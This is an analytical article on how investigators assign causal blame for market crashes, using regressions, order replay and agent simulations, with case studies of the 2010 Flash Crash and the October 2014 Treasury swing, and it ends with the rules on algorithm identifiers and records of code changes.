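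Suppose A reasonably believed that there was a 5% chance of one other trader selling 60 units in the same minute, and had no reason to suspect that anyone would copy it. A's sale would be decisive in that 5% of cases, so A's blame is 0.05. If A instead knew that C would copy it, A knew that selling 60 units would bring 120 units to the market, so its blame is 1. As before, the orders are the same in both cases, but here C's rule is also the same and only A's knowledge differs.

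### Price-impact regressions

An investigator who does not know C's rule can still measure what usually happens after orders like A's. A price-impact regression does this by fitting a straight line. The analyst divides the day into short intervals and calculates the order-flow imbalance in each, meaning the units bought by traders who accepted the going offer minus the units sold by traders who accepted the going bid. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, use a standard formula for the slope:

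λ = Cov(ΔP, OFI) / Var(OFI),

where ΔP is the price change and OFI the imbalance. If λ is 0.01, net selling of 60 units goes with a price fall of 0.60.

This is a reasonable estimate for ordinary orders. It also has the advantage that the slope includes other traders' average reaction to selling, if they usually react within the same interval. A broker who wants to know the cost of selling 60 units on a normal afternoon needs little more.

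Price impact measured in normal trading may not predict price impact in a crash. In the three-seller market, the price does not move until sales pass 100 units. A regression on minutes in which traders sold less than that would give a slope of zero and predict that A, B and C could sell 180 units without moving the price. Real markets have no such sharp threshold, but Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, point out that price impact during a crisis can be far from linear. They list twelve earlier models of how forced selling spreads losses between investors. All twelve used either a linear function or an exponential one, which is linear in the logarithm of the price.

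The regression is also based on the assumption that the selling moved the price. If bad news makes A sell and makes buyers lower their bids, the effect of A's order estimated from the slope will include a fall that would have happened anyway. Pham and colleagues think that such influences cannot be separated in historical Bitcoin data, because order flow, borrowing, traders' positions and outside shocks all vary together.

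### Replaying the recorded orders

Replay uses the order record as the model of the market. The analyst feeds the recorded orders into a copy of the exchange's matching engine, leaving out the suspect's orders or adding others, and sees what price results. She doesn't need a theory of how anyone trades, and the engine's rules are public. But she assumes that everyone else would have sent the same orders whatever she changed. In the three-seller market, a replay without A would still include C's 60 units. The price would still collapse, so the analyst would clear A, which is correct if C decided independently and wrong if C was copying A.

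Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, measured how much this assumption matters. They replayed an hour of recorded orders for one share (86,615 events) and added a single order to buy or sell twice the quantity available at the best price. They repeated this with 100 buy orders and 100 sell orders, each at a different moment. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. After the sales, it returned to that path and stayed there.

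The simulated market had 100 simple traders, who bought or sold at random around their own estimates of the share's value. The simulation ran in pairs. Each trader received the same random numbers in both runs of a pair, but only one run included the large order, so any difference between the runs came from that order. Over 100 pairs, the price settled at a new level after the large order instead of returning to its old path.

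The replayed price drifts back because the recorded orders came from people who were looking at the recorded price, so those orders keep arriving as if the new one had not. The simulated traders could respond to the new order. Those who had traded with the newcomer now held different amounts and valued further units differently, and some accepted the new prices instead of waiting for the ones they wanted. Balch and colleagues note that the simulation's lasting effect is closer to existing models of price impact, but they do not conclude that simulation is always better. Nobody can run the real market both with and without the order to check.

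When an investigator replays the market without a particular order, the remaining orders may be reactions to the one she removed. The longer the period she replays, the more of these reactions it will contain.

Replay is most convincing on a blockchain, a shared ledger that applies transactions one after another by fixed rules. Many blockchain exchanges have no order book and instead use a formula to set the price from the amounts of each asset in a pool. Seoev, Belousov and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of MEV*, used replay to identify which trades create price gaps between pools on the Polygon blockchain. For each arbitrage trade that profited from a gap, they removed earlier transactions, ran the rest again and recalculated the profit. The result is exact because the same transactions in the same order always produce the same prices.

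The study examined 2,526 arbitrage trades from almost 12 hours in February 2026 and used Shapley values to divide the credit for each opportunity among earlier transactions. In 96.7% of cases, one earlier transaction accounted for more than 70% of the positive credit. In one case, an ordinary trade created an opportunity worth 32.58 units of Polygon's currency, and two competing arbitrageurs used up 12.50 and 2.75 units of it before the final trade arrived.

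This is good evidence about what the pools would have done, but weaker evidence about the traders, because their remaining transactions stay as recorded. The two competitors traded after the ordinary trade, probably because of it. This weakness matters less here than in most markets because the periods are so short. In a larger sample, the search had to go back no more than seven blocks, or about 14 seconds, in 99.3% of the cases it could trace. A crash that builds up over half an hour gives people and programs much more time to change what they do.

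### Simulated markets

In a simulation with interacting agents, the analyst writes a rule for every trader and lets the traders respond to one another. She can then remove one trader and see how the others behave, but their behavior follows from the rules she wrote.

Paulin and colleagues used such a market to study a single large seller. It had nearly 11,000 traders, scaled down to save computing time, of five types based on an earlier model that drew on real trading during the crash of May 2010. They added a fund that had to sell everything it held. Its program sold at whatever price it could get, and capped each order at a fixed percentage of the previous minute's trading volume. The cap allows a feedback loop, because if the program's own selling raises the volume, its next orders can be larger.

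They varied the cap and the average time between orders, which ranged from 1 to 60 seconds. They simulated each of 77 combinations 100 times and counted a crash whenever the price fell by more than 5% within five minutes. Crashes became more frequent as the orders grew larger, but for any order size the fund could make a crash less likely by waiting longer between orders. For each pace of selling, crashes almost never happened below a critical order size.

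The simulation can test whether a fund could have sold its shares more slowly without causing a crash. A regulator will often find this more useful than knowing whether the market would have crashed without the seller, because a fund is entitled to sell its shares. The simulation is less helpful for dividing blame among several sellers because, as Paulin and colleagues point out, two traders who sell the same size at the same pace are exactly equivalent to one who sells twice as often.

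The results are also frequencies, whereas a court wants to know about one particular crash. Suppose a simulated market crashes in 80 of 100 runs with a seller and in 5 of 100 without him, and his selling never prevents a crash. Then 75 of the 80 crashes would not have happened without him, so the probability that his selling was a but-for cause of any one of the 80 is 94%. Paired runs like those of Balch and colleagues would let the analyst count these cases directly and see whether his selling ever prevented a crash.

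Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave every action a Shapley share of responsibility in TwinMarket, a simulated share market in which language models play the traders. Their runs had ten traders and lasted 27 steps on average, so a typical run contained about 270 actions. An exact Shapley value requires the outcome for every possible group of participants. *MACIE* (2025), which applies the same formula to whole agents, gives the number of groups as 2<sup>N</sup> for N agents. Three sellers form eight groups, but for 270 actions the number of groups has 82 digits, so Tang and colleagues estimated the shares from random samples.

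They then replaced the ten actions with the highest shares by "safe" actions that experts had chosen. This lowered their measure of market risk by 51% to 78%, depending on which language model played the traders. Replacing ten randomly chosen actions lowered it by at most 8%. The method does find actions that matter to the simulated price. But when it removes one trader's action, it makes the other traders repeat what they did before, even though prices in the simulation can change. In the three-seller market, it would give each seller a one-third share whether or not C was copying A. The ten-action test follows the same procedure, so it could not have revealed this problem. The restriction is surprising because the analyst of a simulation could ask the language models to decide again, though doing so for every sampled group would take far more computation.

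*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reduces the computation needed in a different way. It moves every agent from a baseline to its actual behaviour in small steps and adds up the effect of each step. This requires the outcome to change smoothly. An index of market stress might do so, but a collapse that happens at 101 units and not at 100 does not.

### Whether a simulation can rule anything out

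A simulation doesn't have to reproduce a crash perfectly to be useful, because it can still test whether a proposed explanation works at all. If someone claims that a certain kind of selling is enough to cause a crash, but a realistic simulated market absorbs such selling in every run, the claim is doubtful.

For example, *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (Novotny, 2026) simulates a market in which some investors hold shares bought with borrowed money and must sell if the price falls too far. Other traders keep bids and offers in the book around a reference price, φv + (1 − φ)m, where v is the share's fundamental value, m is the current market price and φ lies between 0 and 1. When φ was 1, these traders kept their orders around the fundamental value, and the market stayed calm. Nobody was forced to sell, even when investors held eight times their own money in shares. When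 φ was 0, the orders followed the market price. With the same borrowing, forced sales then continued throughout the run, and one side of the order book was empty for 66% of events.

The calm runs show that heavy borrowing alone was not enough to cause a crisis in this market, though it did great damage once the waiting orders had lost their anchor. Novotny added no outside selling to the runs that broke down. Someone looking for the order that started the trouble would have found an investor's first forced sale, but if that investor had held no shares, another would probably have been first.

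An earlier paper in Novotny's series considered a different explanation for crises, that market makers withdraw their quotes. In that model, withdrawal thinned the order book but did not start a crisis. But Novotny also cites a Bank of England model in which the withdrawal of fast traders drives the crashes. Whether a simulation rules out this explanation therefore depends on the model used.

Disagreements like this are hard to settle because many models can produce something that looks like a crash. Paulin and colleagues name four, published between 2011 and 2017, that reproduce the characteristic fall and recovery. Their own model does too, and it also matches several statistical regularities of real prices, such as the frequency of very large moves. A model that fails these checks deserves little trust, but one that passes them all can still be wrong about how C would have behaved without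 A. Several models of this type can give the same results for everything anyone could observe but different counterfactuals, as Triantafyllou and colleagues point out. To get a single answer, they add an assumption about how chance events would have turned out under other actions. That assumption is compatible with any pattern of observed behaviour, so data of the same kind can never show it to be false.

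Calibration, which means setting a model's numbers to match real data, also leaves gaps. Paulin and colleagues could set the size cap for their seller from published research on the 2010 crash, which put it at 9% of the previous minute's volume. They had no such figure for the time between orders, so they chose ten seconds as a reasonable value, although their own results showed that crashes were very sensitive to it. (A complete order record would supply this number, but not the rules of all the traders who responded.)

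Pham and colleagues show how much those rules can matter. They simulated a Bitcoin futures market with four types of trader and varied the source of the traders' habits. When a language model proposed the habits from summaries of real market data, the simulated market crashed in 17.6% of runs. When the researchers drew the habits at random from a wide range, it crashed in 0.8%. They sensibly make causal claims only about the simulator, not about the real Bitcoin market.

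Suppose an investigator has two models of a crash. Both produce a crash in 80% of runs when the accused seller takes part, so the actual crash gives her no reason to prefer either model. Without the seller, the first produces a crash in 5% of runs and the second in 70%. Assuming again that his selling never prevents a crash, the probability that he was a but-for cause is 94% under the first model and 12.5% under the second. If she trusts the models equally, the average is 53%, just enough for a civil case. If she trusts the second slightly more, 55 to 45, the average drops to 49% and the case fails.

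## Two market crashes examined with detailed trading data

On 6 May 2010 the E-mini fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23, with no news to explain either move. Economists, regulators and prosecutors have studied this Flash Crash with unusually detailed data. They have blamed a mutual fund's sell program, high-frequency traders, order flow that drove market makers away, a breakdown in arbitrage and Navinder Sarao's spoofing. In 2014 US government bond prices made a similarly sharp move and quickly reversed. Five agencies examined that episode with better data and found no single cause.

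### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Share prices had been falling for much of the day because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. All times are New York time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group, later identified as Waddell & Reed, starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| About 2:42 | The E-mini's steepest fall begins |
| 2:45:28 | Bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain in the order book, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and CME's system pauses trading for five seconds |
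| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) report in *The Flash Crash* that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 within about four minutes, and that Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000.

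### The sell program

In an explanation published at the end of September 2010, the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC concluded that the fund's program had set off the crash in a market already under strain. The fund wanted to hedge shares it owned. Its execution algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. High-frequency traders and others bought the first contracts. When trading volume rose, the program sold faster (CNNMoney, 2010).

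*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this feedback loop, which Paulin and colleagues later built into their simulated seller. The strength of the loop depended on how often buyers resold the contracts. Suppose other traders trade B contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract the program sells leads to k trades within the minute, counting the first sale and every resale. Volume then settles at B/(1 − 0.09k). If every buyer keeps what he buys, k is 1 and the program raises volume by only 10%. If each contract changes hands six times, volume more than doubles, and at twelve times it grows without limit. The fund's setting is 9% in every case, so the difference comes from the rules the other traders follow.

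CME Group objected on 1 October that the fund's orders were legitimate and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

The staff report's figures are consistent with this, so the two sides disagree mainly about how to interpret the numbers. A trader's share of volume is a poor measure of how much selling they added, because volume counts a contract again each time someone resells it. Another paper, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), found that high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, while their combined position changed by about 200. It also found that, between 2:32 and the low, accounts that ended the day as clear net sellers together sold 83,599 more contracts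 than they bought. The fund's 35,000 contracts come to about 42% of that total.

Other sellers accounted for the remaining contracts, about 48,600. Like trader C in the three-seller example, they may have sold independently or in reaction to the fund, and the trading records show when they sold but not why. If they were reacting to the fund, it could be a but-for cause of the crash.

The size of the sale does not explain the crash by itself. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, used about 400,000 orders in individual US shares to estimate how far a sale of a given size moves a price, and scaled the result up to index futures. Their formula predicts that the fund's sale would lower the price by 0.61%, but the price fell by 5.12%. They suggest that the fund's unusually fast selling may have magnified the fall, which is plausible, but the formula does not include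 speed. The fund had also sold fewer than half of its contracts when the price reached its low, so something must have amplified the effect of its selling at least eightfold.

Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* reports that Waddell & Reed had made similar trades for decades, but the staff report found that the firm's change in E-mini position that day was the largest by any trader since the start of the year. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) read the staff report as blaming "no one culprit", although he was a commissioner of one of the two agencies whose staff wrote it.

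The fund's own trading data settled at least one argument about the program. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), who had this data, found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. This contradicts Nanex, a market data firm, which claimed that the fund never sent an order that could trade at once. That would mean the fund always waited for buyers to come to it.

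### High-frequency traders

Kirilenko and colleagues used the CFTC's audit trail of E-mini trades for 3 to 6 May. For each trade, it listed the buyer's and seller's account numbers and showed which of them had accepted the other's waiting order. On the day of the crash, 15,422 accounts traded. The researchers looked for accounts that traded often but held little, and found 195. They classified the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the other 179 as market makers.

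The 16 accounts rarely held more than 4,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed the fund's 75,000. They bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes of the fall, and some of them then sold aggressively as the price neared its low. The researchers tested second by second whether these accounts responded to price changes differently during the fall, and found almost no statistically significant difference.

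In a 2014 revision, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The journal version by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) claims only that these traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The narrower claim is easier to defend because a program can help cause a crash while trading exactly as it does every day.

The 2014 revision describes a practice that might have had this effect. When only a few contracts remain at the best bid, fast traders sell to those last bidders and immediately post their own orders around the next price down. On the three days before the crash, the 16 accounts made 34% of all sales to waiting bidders, but 55% of sales in the last 100 contracts before each price drop. On a calm day this makes the price move a few milliseconds sooner. On 6 May the researchers counted 4,377 such drops, more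 than on the previous three days combined, so the practice could have done damage far more often. However, the accounts' share of the last 100 contracts fell to 39% that day.

The researchers could not tell whether the market would have crashed without these 16 accounts, because that depends on how everyone else would have traded. They also had no data on unfilled orders, so they could not see which bids the accounts withdrew. Few others can check their work because the data are confidential and the CFTC shut off academic access after the first results came out.

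### Toxic order flow

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara blamed the behaviour of market makers. Order flow is "toxic" to a market maker when the people it trades with know more than it does about where the price is going. The market maker loses money on these trades and may withdraw from the market.

Their measure of toxicity, VPIN, divides trading into n consecutive batches of V contracts each and averages the imbalance between buying and selling:

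VPIN = Σ |V<sub>buy</sub> − V<sub>sell</sub>| / (nV).

VPIN is 0.4 if buyers start the trades for 700 of every 1,000 contracts and sellers start the trades for the other 300. Easley and his co-authors found abnormally toxic order flow in the hours before the crash.

The economists Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko objected that VPIN peaked after the crash, and that it seemed to predict volatility mostly because it rises mechanically with trading activity. Anyone with a complete record of trades can check both points. Even if toxicity did rise first, blaming it for the crash would require showing that market makers withdrew because of it. Their programs may instead have been following a simple limit on losses or volatility.

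### Broken arbitrage

Menkveld and Yueshen studied the connections between markets. An exchange-traded fund called SPY holds the shares in the S&P 500, so its price should move with the E-mini's. If someone sells a lot of E-minis, arbitrageurs normally buy them and sell SPY, which passes the selling on to buyers in the share market. When arbitrageurs stop, a large seller has to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone.

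Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, reports that bids and offers in different markets drifted unusually far apart seconds before prices plunged, both for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 shares in the index that crashed most heavily. The journal article calls its evidence "suggestive", which seems right given the timing. According to Aldrich and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen put the breakdown in arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY at roughly 2:44:27. That is a minute before the low but more than two minutes after the steep fall began. The breakdown could explain why the last minute was so bad, but not why the fall started.

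It is also unclear why the arbitrage failed. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders for SPY on Nasdaq kept responding to E-mini price changes within the usual 7 to 8 milliseconds until CME paused trading, so information was still getting through when the prices separated. After the pause, the response disappeared for several minutes. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that arbitrageurs had bought E-minis and sold SPY as prices fell, until they reached their position limits. This is a guess about the state of the firms' algorithms, and an investigator would need to know the firms' limits to confirm it.

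The separation was expensive for the fund. When the gap was widest, the best offer for the E-mini was more than 1% below the best bid for SPY. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen puts the fund's extra cost at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. He calls the fund a victim of the crash and says the crash's true cause is still not understood.

### Sarao's orders

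In 2015 the CFTC and the Department of Justice accused Sarao of spoofing on at least twelve days, including 6 May 2010, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. His program typically offered 600 contracts at each of four prices, from the fourth-best offer to the seventh-best, for a total of 2,400. The CFTC alleged that on the day of the crash his orders put $170 million to more than $200 million of "persistent downward pressure" on the price. It said that for a time they made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the book and nearly equalled the entire buy side. Because Sarao pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether his orders had helped to cause the crash.

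Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested the allegation with E-mini order book data bought from CME. The data contained every change at the ten best bid and ten best offer prices, timed to the millisecond, but did not identify traders. The researchers therefore could not pick out Sarao's orders and could only check whether the order book matched what the alleged layering would have produced.

In the half hour before the crash, offers outnumbered bids by far more than usual. The four best price levels were fairly balanced, and the excess was in the fifth to tenth. The government said Sarao's orders were in the fourth to seventh, and some of the deeper excess may have been old orders that the falling price had left behind. But the order book looked similar on several days in late April and early May when there was no crash.

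The researchers then measured whether deep imbalances predict price falls. They took 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 and fitted

r<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>d<sub>t−1</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>,

where r is the price change over five seconds, in basis points (hundredths of a percent), and d is the number of contracts on offer minus the number bid for in the five seconds before. An extra 2,400 contracts on offer at the fourth to seventh levels went with a fall of 0.0135 basis points. The E-mini fell about 500 in the crash. When the researchers left out 6 May, the estimate dropped to 0.0084 and was no longer statistically significant. A second model, which followed the effect of a sudden block of 2,400 offers for about two minutes, also gave no more than two hundredths of a basis point.

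Even if 2,400 contracts stayed on offer for an hour and pushed the price down again every five seconds, the 720 pushes would add up to less than 10 basis points, or 2% of the fall.

The CFTC's expert, Terry Hendershott, concluded that large imbalances affect later prices. When Aldrich and colleagues used all ten price levels, as he did, their estimate had the same sign and a similar size, but it was not statistically significant. The two analyses therefore differ less on the average effect of an imbalance than on whether Sarao mattered.

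An average over 34 days, only one of which had a crash, is weak evidence about what happens when bids are already running out. Suppose a large market maker's program withdraws all its bids whenever visible offers outnumber bids by ten to one. On most days this would never happen, so the regression would show no effect. On 6 May the same rule could have removed a large part of the remaining bids at once. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that if programs were monitoring for deep imbalances and other traders left the market as a result, "such a mechanism cannot be disproven ex-post". They also point out that analysts have never had the specifications of the algorithms trading that day.

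So they conclude that Sarao was probably not a but-for cause of the crash. They also argue that even if he was, he could not have foreseen it. This second argument is stronger, because he had allegedly done the same thing on many other days and nothing comparable had followed. It was also relevant to his sentencing, since US sentencing guidelines for fraud count only reasonably foreseeable losses.

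Aldrich and colleagues prefer the staff report's explanation and built a simulation to make it precise. In the simulation, two fast traders sell to every bidder at the best price after a quick fall and buy after a quick rise. A third agent represents everyone else and trades or posts orders at random. When the third agent acted in 70% of periods, the price crashed in 11 of 100 runs, and in 22 when the researchers added selling pressure modelled on the fund's program. When the third agent acted in only 50% of periods, the price crashed in 53 runs without the added selling and 68 with it.

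These results only partly support blaming the fund for the crashes. If its extra selling never prevents a crash, it was a but-for cause of half the crashes in the first market (11 of 22) and 22% of those in the second (15 of 68). Most crashes in the second market, which had fewer ordinary traders, would therefore have happened without the fund.

Aldrich and colleagues also found a problem with the data traders were receiving. From 2:42:45, reports of some SPY trades made away from the exchanges arrived late, and the public price feed switched between current and outdated prices. Firms had to mark a report as late only if it was delayed by more than 90 seconds, so for three and a half minutes the old prices looked current. The researchers counted 878 quarter-second intervals that day in which SPY's reported prices differed by more than 50 cents, and no more than one on any other day in their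 sample.

Programs may have stopped bidding because they could no longer estimate SPY's value. Or the reports may have been late because trading was so fast, which would make the delay a symptom of the crash. To tell which, Aldrich and colleagues say they would need to know which feeds the programs relied on and under what conditions the programs withdrew. A complete order record would show when each program withdrew, but not its feeds or its conditions for withdrawing.

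### Disagreements about facts and about the word "cause"

| Account | Data used | Cause named | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC and SEC staff | Trading records and order book summaries | The fund's sell program in a strained market | Evidence that the market would have crashed without the program |
| CME Group | Volume figures | Bad news and a market short of buyers | Evidence that the program's sales made others sell or withdraw |
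| Kirilenko and colleagues | E-mini trades by account, without unfilled orders | A large selling imbalance, which high-frequency traders made worse | Evidence that the price would have fallen as far without high-frequency traders |
| Easley and co-authors | E-mini prices and volume | Toxic order flow | An accurate measure of toxicity that rose only during or after the crash |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | The fund's own trades, and prices in several markets | Broken arbitrage, as a contributing factor | Evidence that arbitrageurs were still linking the markets during the plunge |
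| US government, 2015 | Sarao's orders and the order book | Spoofing, as a contributing factor | Evidence that no other trader reacted to his orders |
| Aldrich and colleagues | Ten levels of the order book, without names | The fund's program in a strained market, and probably not Sarao | Evidence that traders withdrew because of offers deep in the book |

Records can settle some of these factual disagreements. The fund's own data showed that Nanex's claim about the fund's orders was wrong, and whether VPIN peaked before or after the crash can be calculated. Both disagreements came from missing or badly classified data.

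CME and the agencies' staff agree on most of the facts but use different standards of cause. The staff asked what set off the fall in a weak market, while CME cited the fund's share of trading. Kirilenko and colleagues' 2014 conclusion also depends on what "cause" means. If contributing causes count, their evidence points to high-frequency traders as one of several.

The dispute over Sarao is partly about meaning too, because the government alleged that he contributed to the crash, while Aldrich and colleagues mostly ask whether it would have happened without him. But they also deny that he contributed materially, and that depends on a factual question, which is why the bids disappeared. An order book with names would show who withdrew and when, but not whether a firm's program was responding to the fund's sales, Sarao's offers, the outdated SPY prices or its own losses, since all of these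 were present within a few minutes of one another. Here hidden decision logic matters more than missing data. The dispute over arbitrage falls in between, since investigators could get the arbitrageurs' positions from fuller records but would have to ask the firms for their limits.

### US government bonds, 15 October 2014

On the morning of 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds, called Treasuries, rose sharply and fell back within twelve minutes. Traders usually follow the yield, which falls when the price rises. At 8:30 the government released slightly disappointing retail sales figures, and the yield on the ten-year bond fell by 0.11 percentage points in 25 minutes, compared with the fall of about 0.02 points that past releases suggested. An hour later, with no news, the yield dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% between 9:33 and 9:39, then climbed back to 1.99% by 9:45.

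In *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*, published in 2015, the U.S. Department of the Treasury presents the findings of an investigation by its own staff and those of the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the SEC and the CFTC. The staff had trades and order books for that day and 16 others from the main electronic platforms for Treasuries and from the futures exchange, with participants' identities and times to the millisecond. These data combined the account-level detail that Kirilenko and colleagues had with the order book that Aldrich and colleagues had.

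The staff could rule out several explanations. They found no exceptionally large trade. There were purchases of 3,000 ten-year futures contracts at 9:33:45 and 2,100 at 9:34:07, but trades of that size were common on the other days and did not usually move prices much. Few stop-loss orders took effect. No type of trader changed its overall position by much during the twelve minutes.

Principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely by computer, did 73.5% of the trading in the ten-year bond on the electronic platform while its price was rising. Some of their programs bought aggressively by accepting other traders' offers, while others posted offers and sold. The buying might have been hedging, since a market-making program that has sold too much will buy some back. The staff checked each algorithm separately and found that most of the aggressive purchases added to the firm's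 existing position. They concluded that these purchases were unlikely to be hedges and that the firms were using more than one kind of strategy.

This is probably the best example in either investigation of learning about decision logic from trading records. It shows what the aggressive programs were not doing, but they could still have been following the trend, reacting to the thin order book or copying a signal from another market.

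The turning point is also hard to interpret. Traders in Treasury futures can see only the ten best prices on each side of the book. At about 9:39, the rising price of the 30-year contract brought into view several large sell orders that had been waiting for some time. The price turned at that moment, and most of the orders never filled. If programs reversed because they saw those orders, unfilled orders away from the best price can matter a great deal in a stressed market, as the government had alleged in Sarao's case. But this is one coincidence in one market, and a program could have had other reasons to stop buying after such a fast rise.

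The staff said they did not know whether two other oddities had anything to do with the price. Near the start of the twelve minutes, a few firms that hardly traded that day cancelled a very large number of futures orders far from the market price. The messages slowed the exchange's matching engine, and some trading programs change their behaviour when they detect such delays. Firms also traded with themselves unusually often, probably because one of a firm's programs traded with another. These trades made up 14.9% of volume in the ten-year bond during the rise, against 5.6% on the comparison days.

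They found no single cause. InvestmentNews' *Banks and speed traders faulted for huge Oct. 15 Treasury price swing* (2015) nevertheless assigned blame in its headline. Both groups did pull back. Banks widened the gap between their bids and offers, and for short periods offered almost no bonds for sale. Principal trading firms kept the gap narrow but offered to trade smaller amounts. This helps explain why prices moved so easily, but it doesn't explain the eager buying at 9:33.

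Some of the answer may be in data that the staff did not have. Their records left out trades between dealers and their customers, which take place away from these platforms, as well as interest rate swaps and options. The gap matters most for the banks. A bank often buys on a platform to replace bonds it has just sold to a customer, so without the customer's trade the staff could not easily tell a hedge from a bet. Options records could also confirm or refute some traders' belief that dealers had taken over large options positions that would force them to buy Treasuries when prices became volatile.

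Missing data are a less convincing explanation for the twelve minutes themselves. The banks' aggressive purchases and sales of Treasuries roughly balanced while the price was rising, although they did buy futures. If customers had suddenly bought a lot of bonds from the banks, the banks should have been buying heavily on the platforms to replace them. The principal trading firms did most of the aggressive buying, and they rarely have customers, so their trades on these platforms probably show most of what they did. The staff did not know what rules the firms' programs were following. Ten firms did 94% of this group's trading in the Treasury market itself that day, so investigators would have needed the code and internal logs of only those ten to examine nearly all of it.

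## Access to source code and algorithm records

The agencies that examined the 2014 Treasury episode had the orders but not the programs behind them. A regulator can ask for the name of the program that produced each order, its source code (the instructions that programmers wrote), its settings and past versions, and a log of the data it received. She can also interview the people who built and ran it, or read their messages. These records would help in the 10:40 example, where an account bought 10 units and then withdrew an offer of 500.

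| Record | What it could show about the orders | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm identifier | Whether one program sent both the bid and the offer, and what else it traded | Decision logic, by making comparisons easier | How the program works |
| Source code | Whether the program cancels everything after any fill | Decision logic | The program's settings and inputs at 10:40 |
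| Settings and version history | How close buyers had to come before the program withdrew the offer, and who chose that distance | Algorithm state, and sometimes intent | Why that person chose it |
| Logged inputs | Whether a client had just backed out of a private deal | Algorithm state | What rule the program applied to the inputs |
| Messages and interviews | Whether anyone wanted a decoy | Intent | Whether the speaker is honest and remembers correctly |

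No row covers cause, because the price without these orders would have depended on other firms' programs.

### Algorithm identifiers

Since 2018, EU rules have required trading venues to record the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision behind each order, and the person or algorithm responsible for its execution. Britain kept the article that requires this, *Identification of the relevant parties*, after leaving the EU. If Halden's shares traded in London, the pension fund would appear as the client. The field for the broker's investment decision would be blank because the fund itself decided to buy, and the execution field would contain the code name of the broker's algorithm.

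The firm chooses the algorithm's code name. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the name must be unique to each set of code or trading strategy, regardless of the markets it trades in. The firm must use the name consistently and can never give it to another algorithm. The name can have up to 50 characters and does not have to describe what the algorithm does.

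Identifiers are still very useful because they let an investigator collect every order from one program over several months without mixing in the firm's other programs. This gives her a better chance of finding the program's rule. In the Treasury case, agency staff had checked each algorithm separately, so they could argue that the aggressive purchases were probably not hedges.

Identifiers are less helpful when firms disagree about what counts as one algorithm. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, warns in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that some firms may treat trading in many instruments and venues as one strategy, while others may claim to have thousands. Supervisors then struggle to tell which strategy caused abusive or disorderly trading, especially if a firm runs several algorithms at once. A firm can also be wrong about what it is running. Knight Capital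 wrongly believed that all eight of its servers had the same code, so it would presumably have given them the same identifier.

ESMA's remedy is to define a strategy as a set of decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective. It expects each strategy to be distinguishable and to result in observable trading behaviour. This common definition should make firms' lists easier to compare, but supervisors would still have to rely on each firm's own description of the objective.

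High-frequency firms must keep their own, more detailed order records. The FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28* includes a free-text field for a client's instructions and a true-or-false field for whether an order is part of a formal market-making strategy. Another field gives the exact time of the firm's initial decision to deal, but a spoofing case depends on when the trader decided to cancel.

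In Britain, trading venues report transactions to the FCA on behalf of certain firms, many of them foreign, that do not report themselves. From April 2028, these reports will no longer have to identify a human decision maker, but they will still have to identify an algorithm. The FCA thinks that collecting personal details may discourage foreign firms from trading in Britain, and says it can ask the firm or another public authority for a name when it needs one. Under the new order-record rules in the FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026), the venue likewise records the algorithm behind these firms' orders, if there was one, and otherwise leaves the field blank.

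### Records of tests and changes

A code name is more useful if the regulator can look up the program's history. The main EU rules on this are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6, which Britain kept. Before deploying an algorithm that executes orders, a firm must test it away from the live market and get authorisation from someone designated by senior management. The firm must also limit in advance what the algorithm can trade, and must review all its algorithms every year.

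For each material change to its trading software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for every order. If an account began cancelling its large orders on 3 March, an investigator can therefore ask what changed on 2 March and who approved it. The investigator can then ask the people involved to explain the change.

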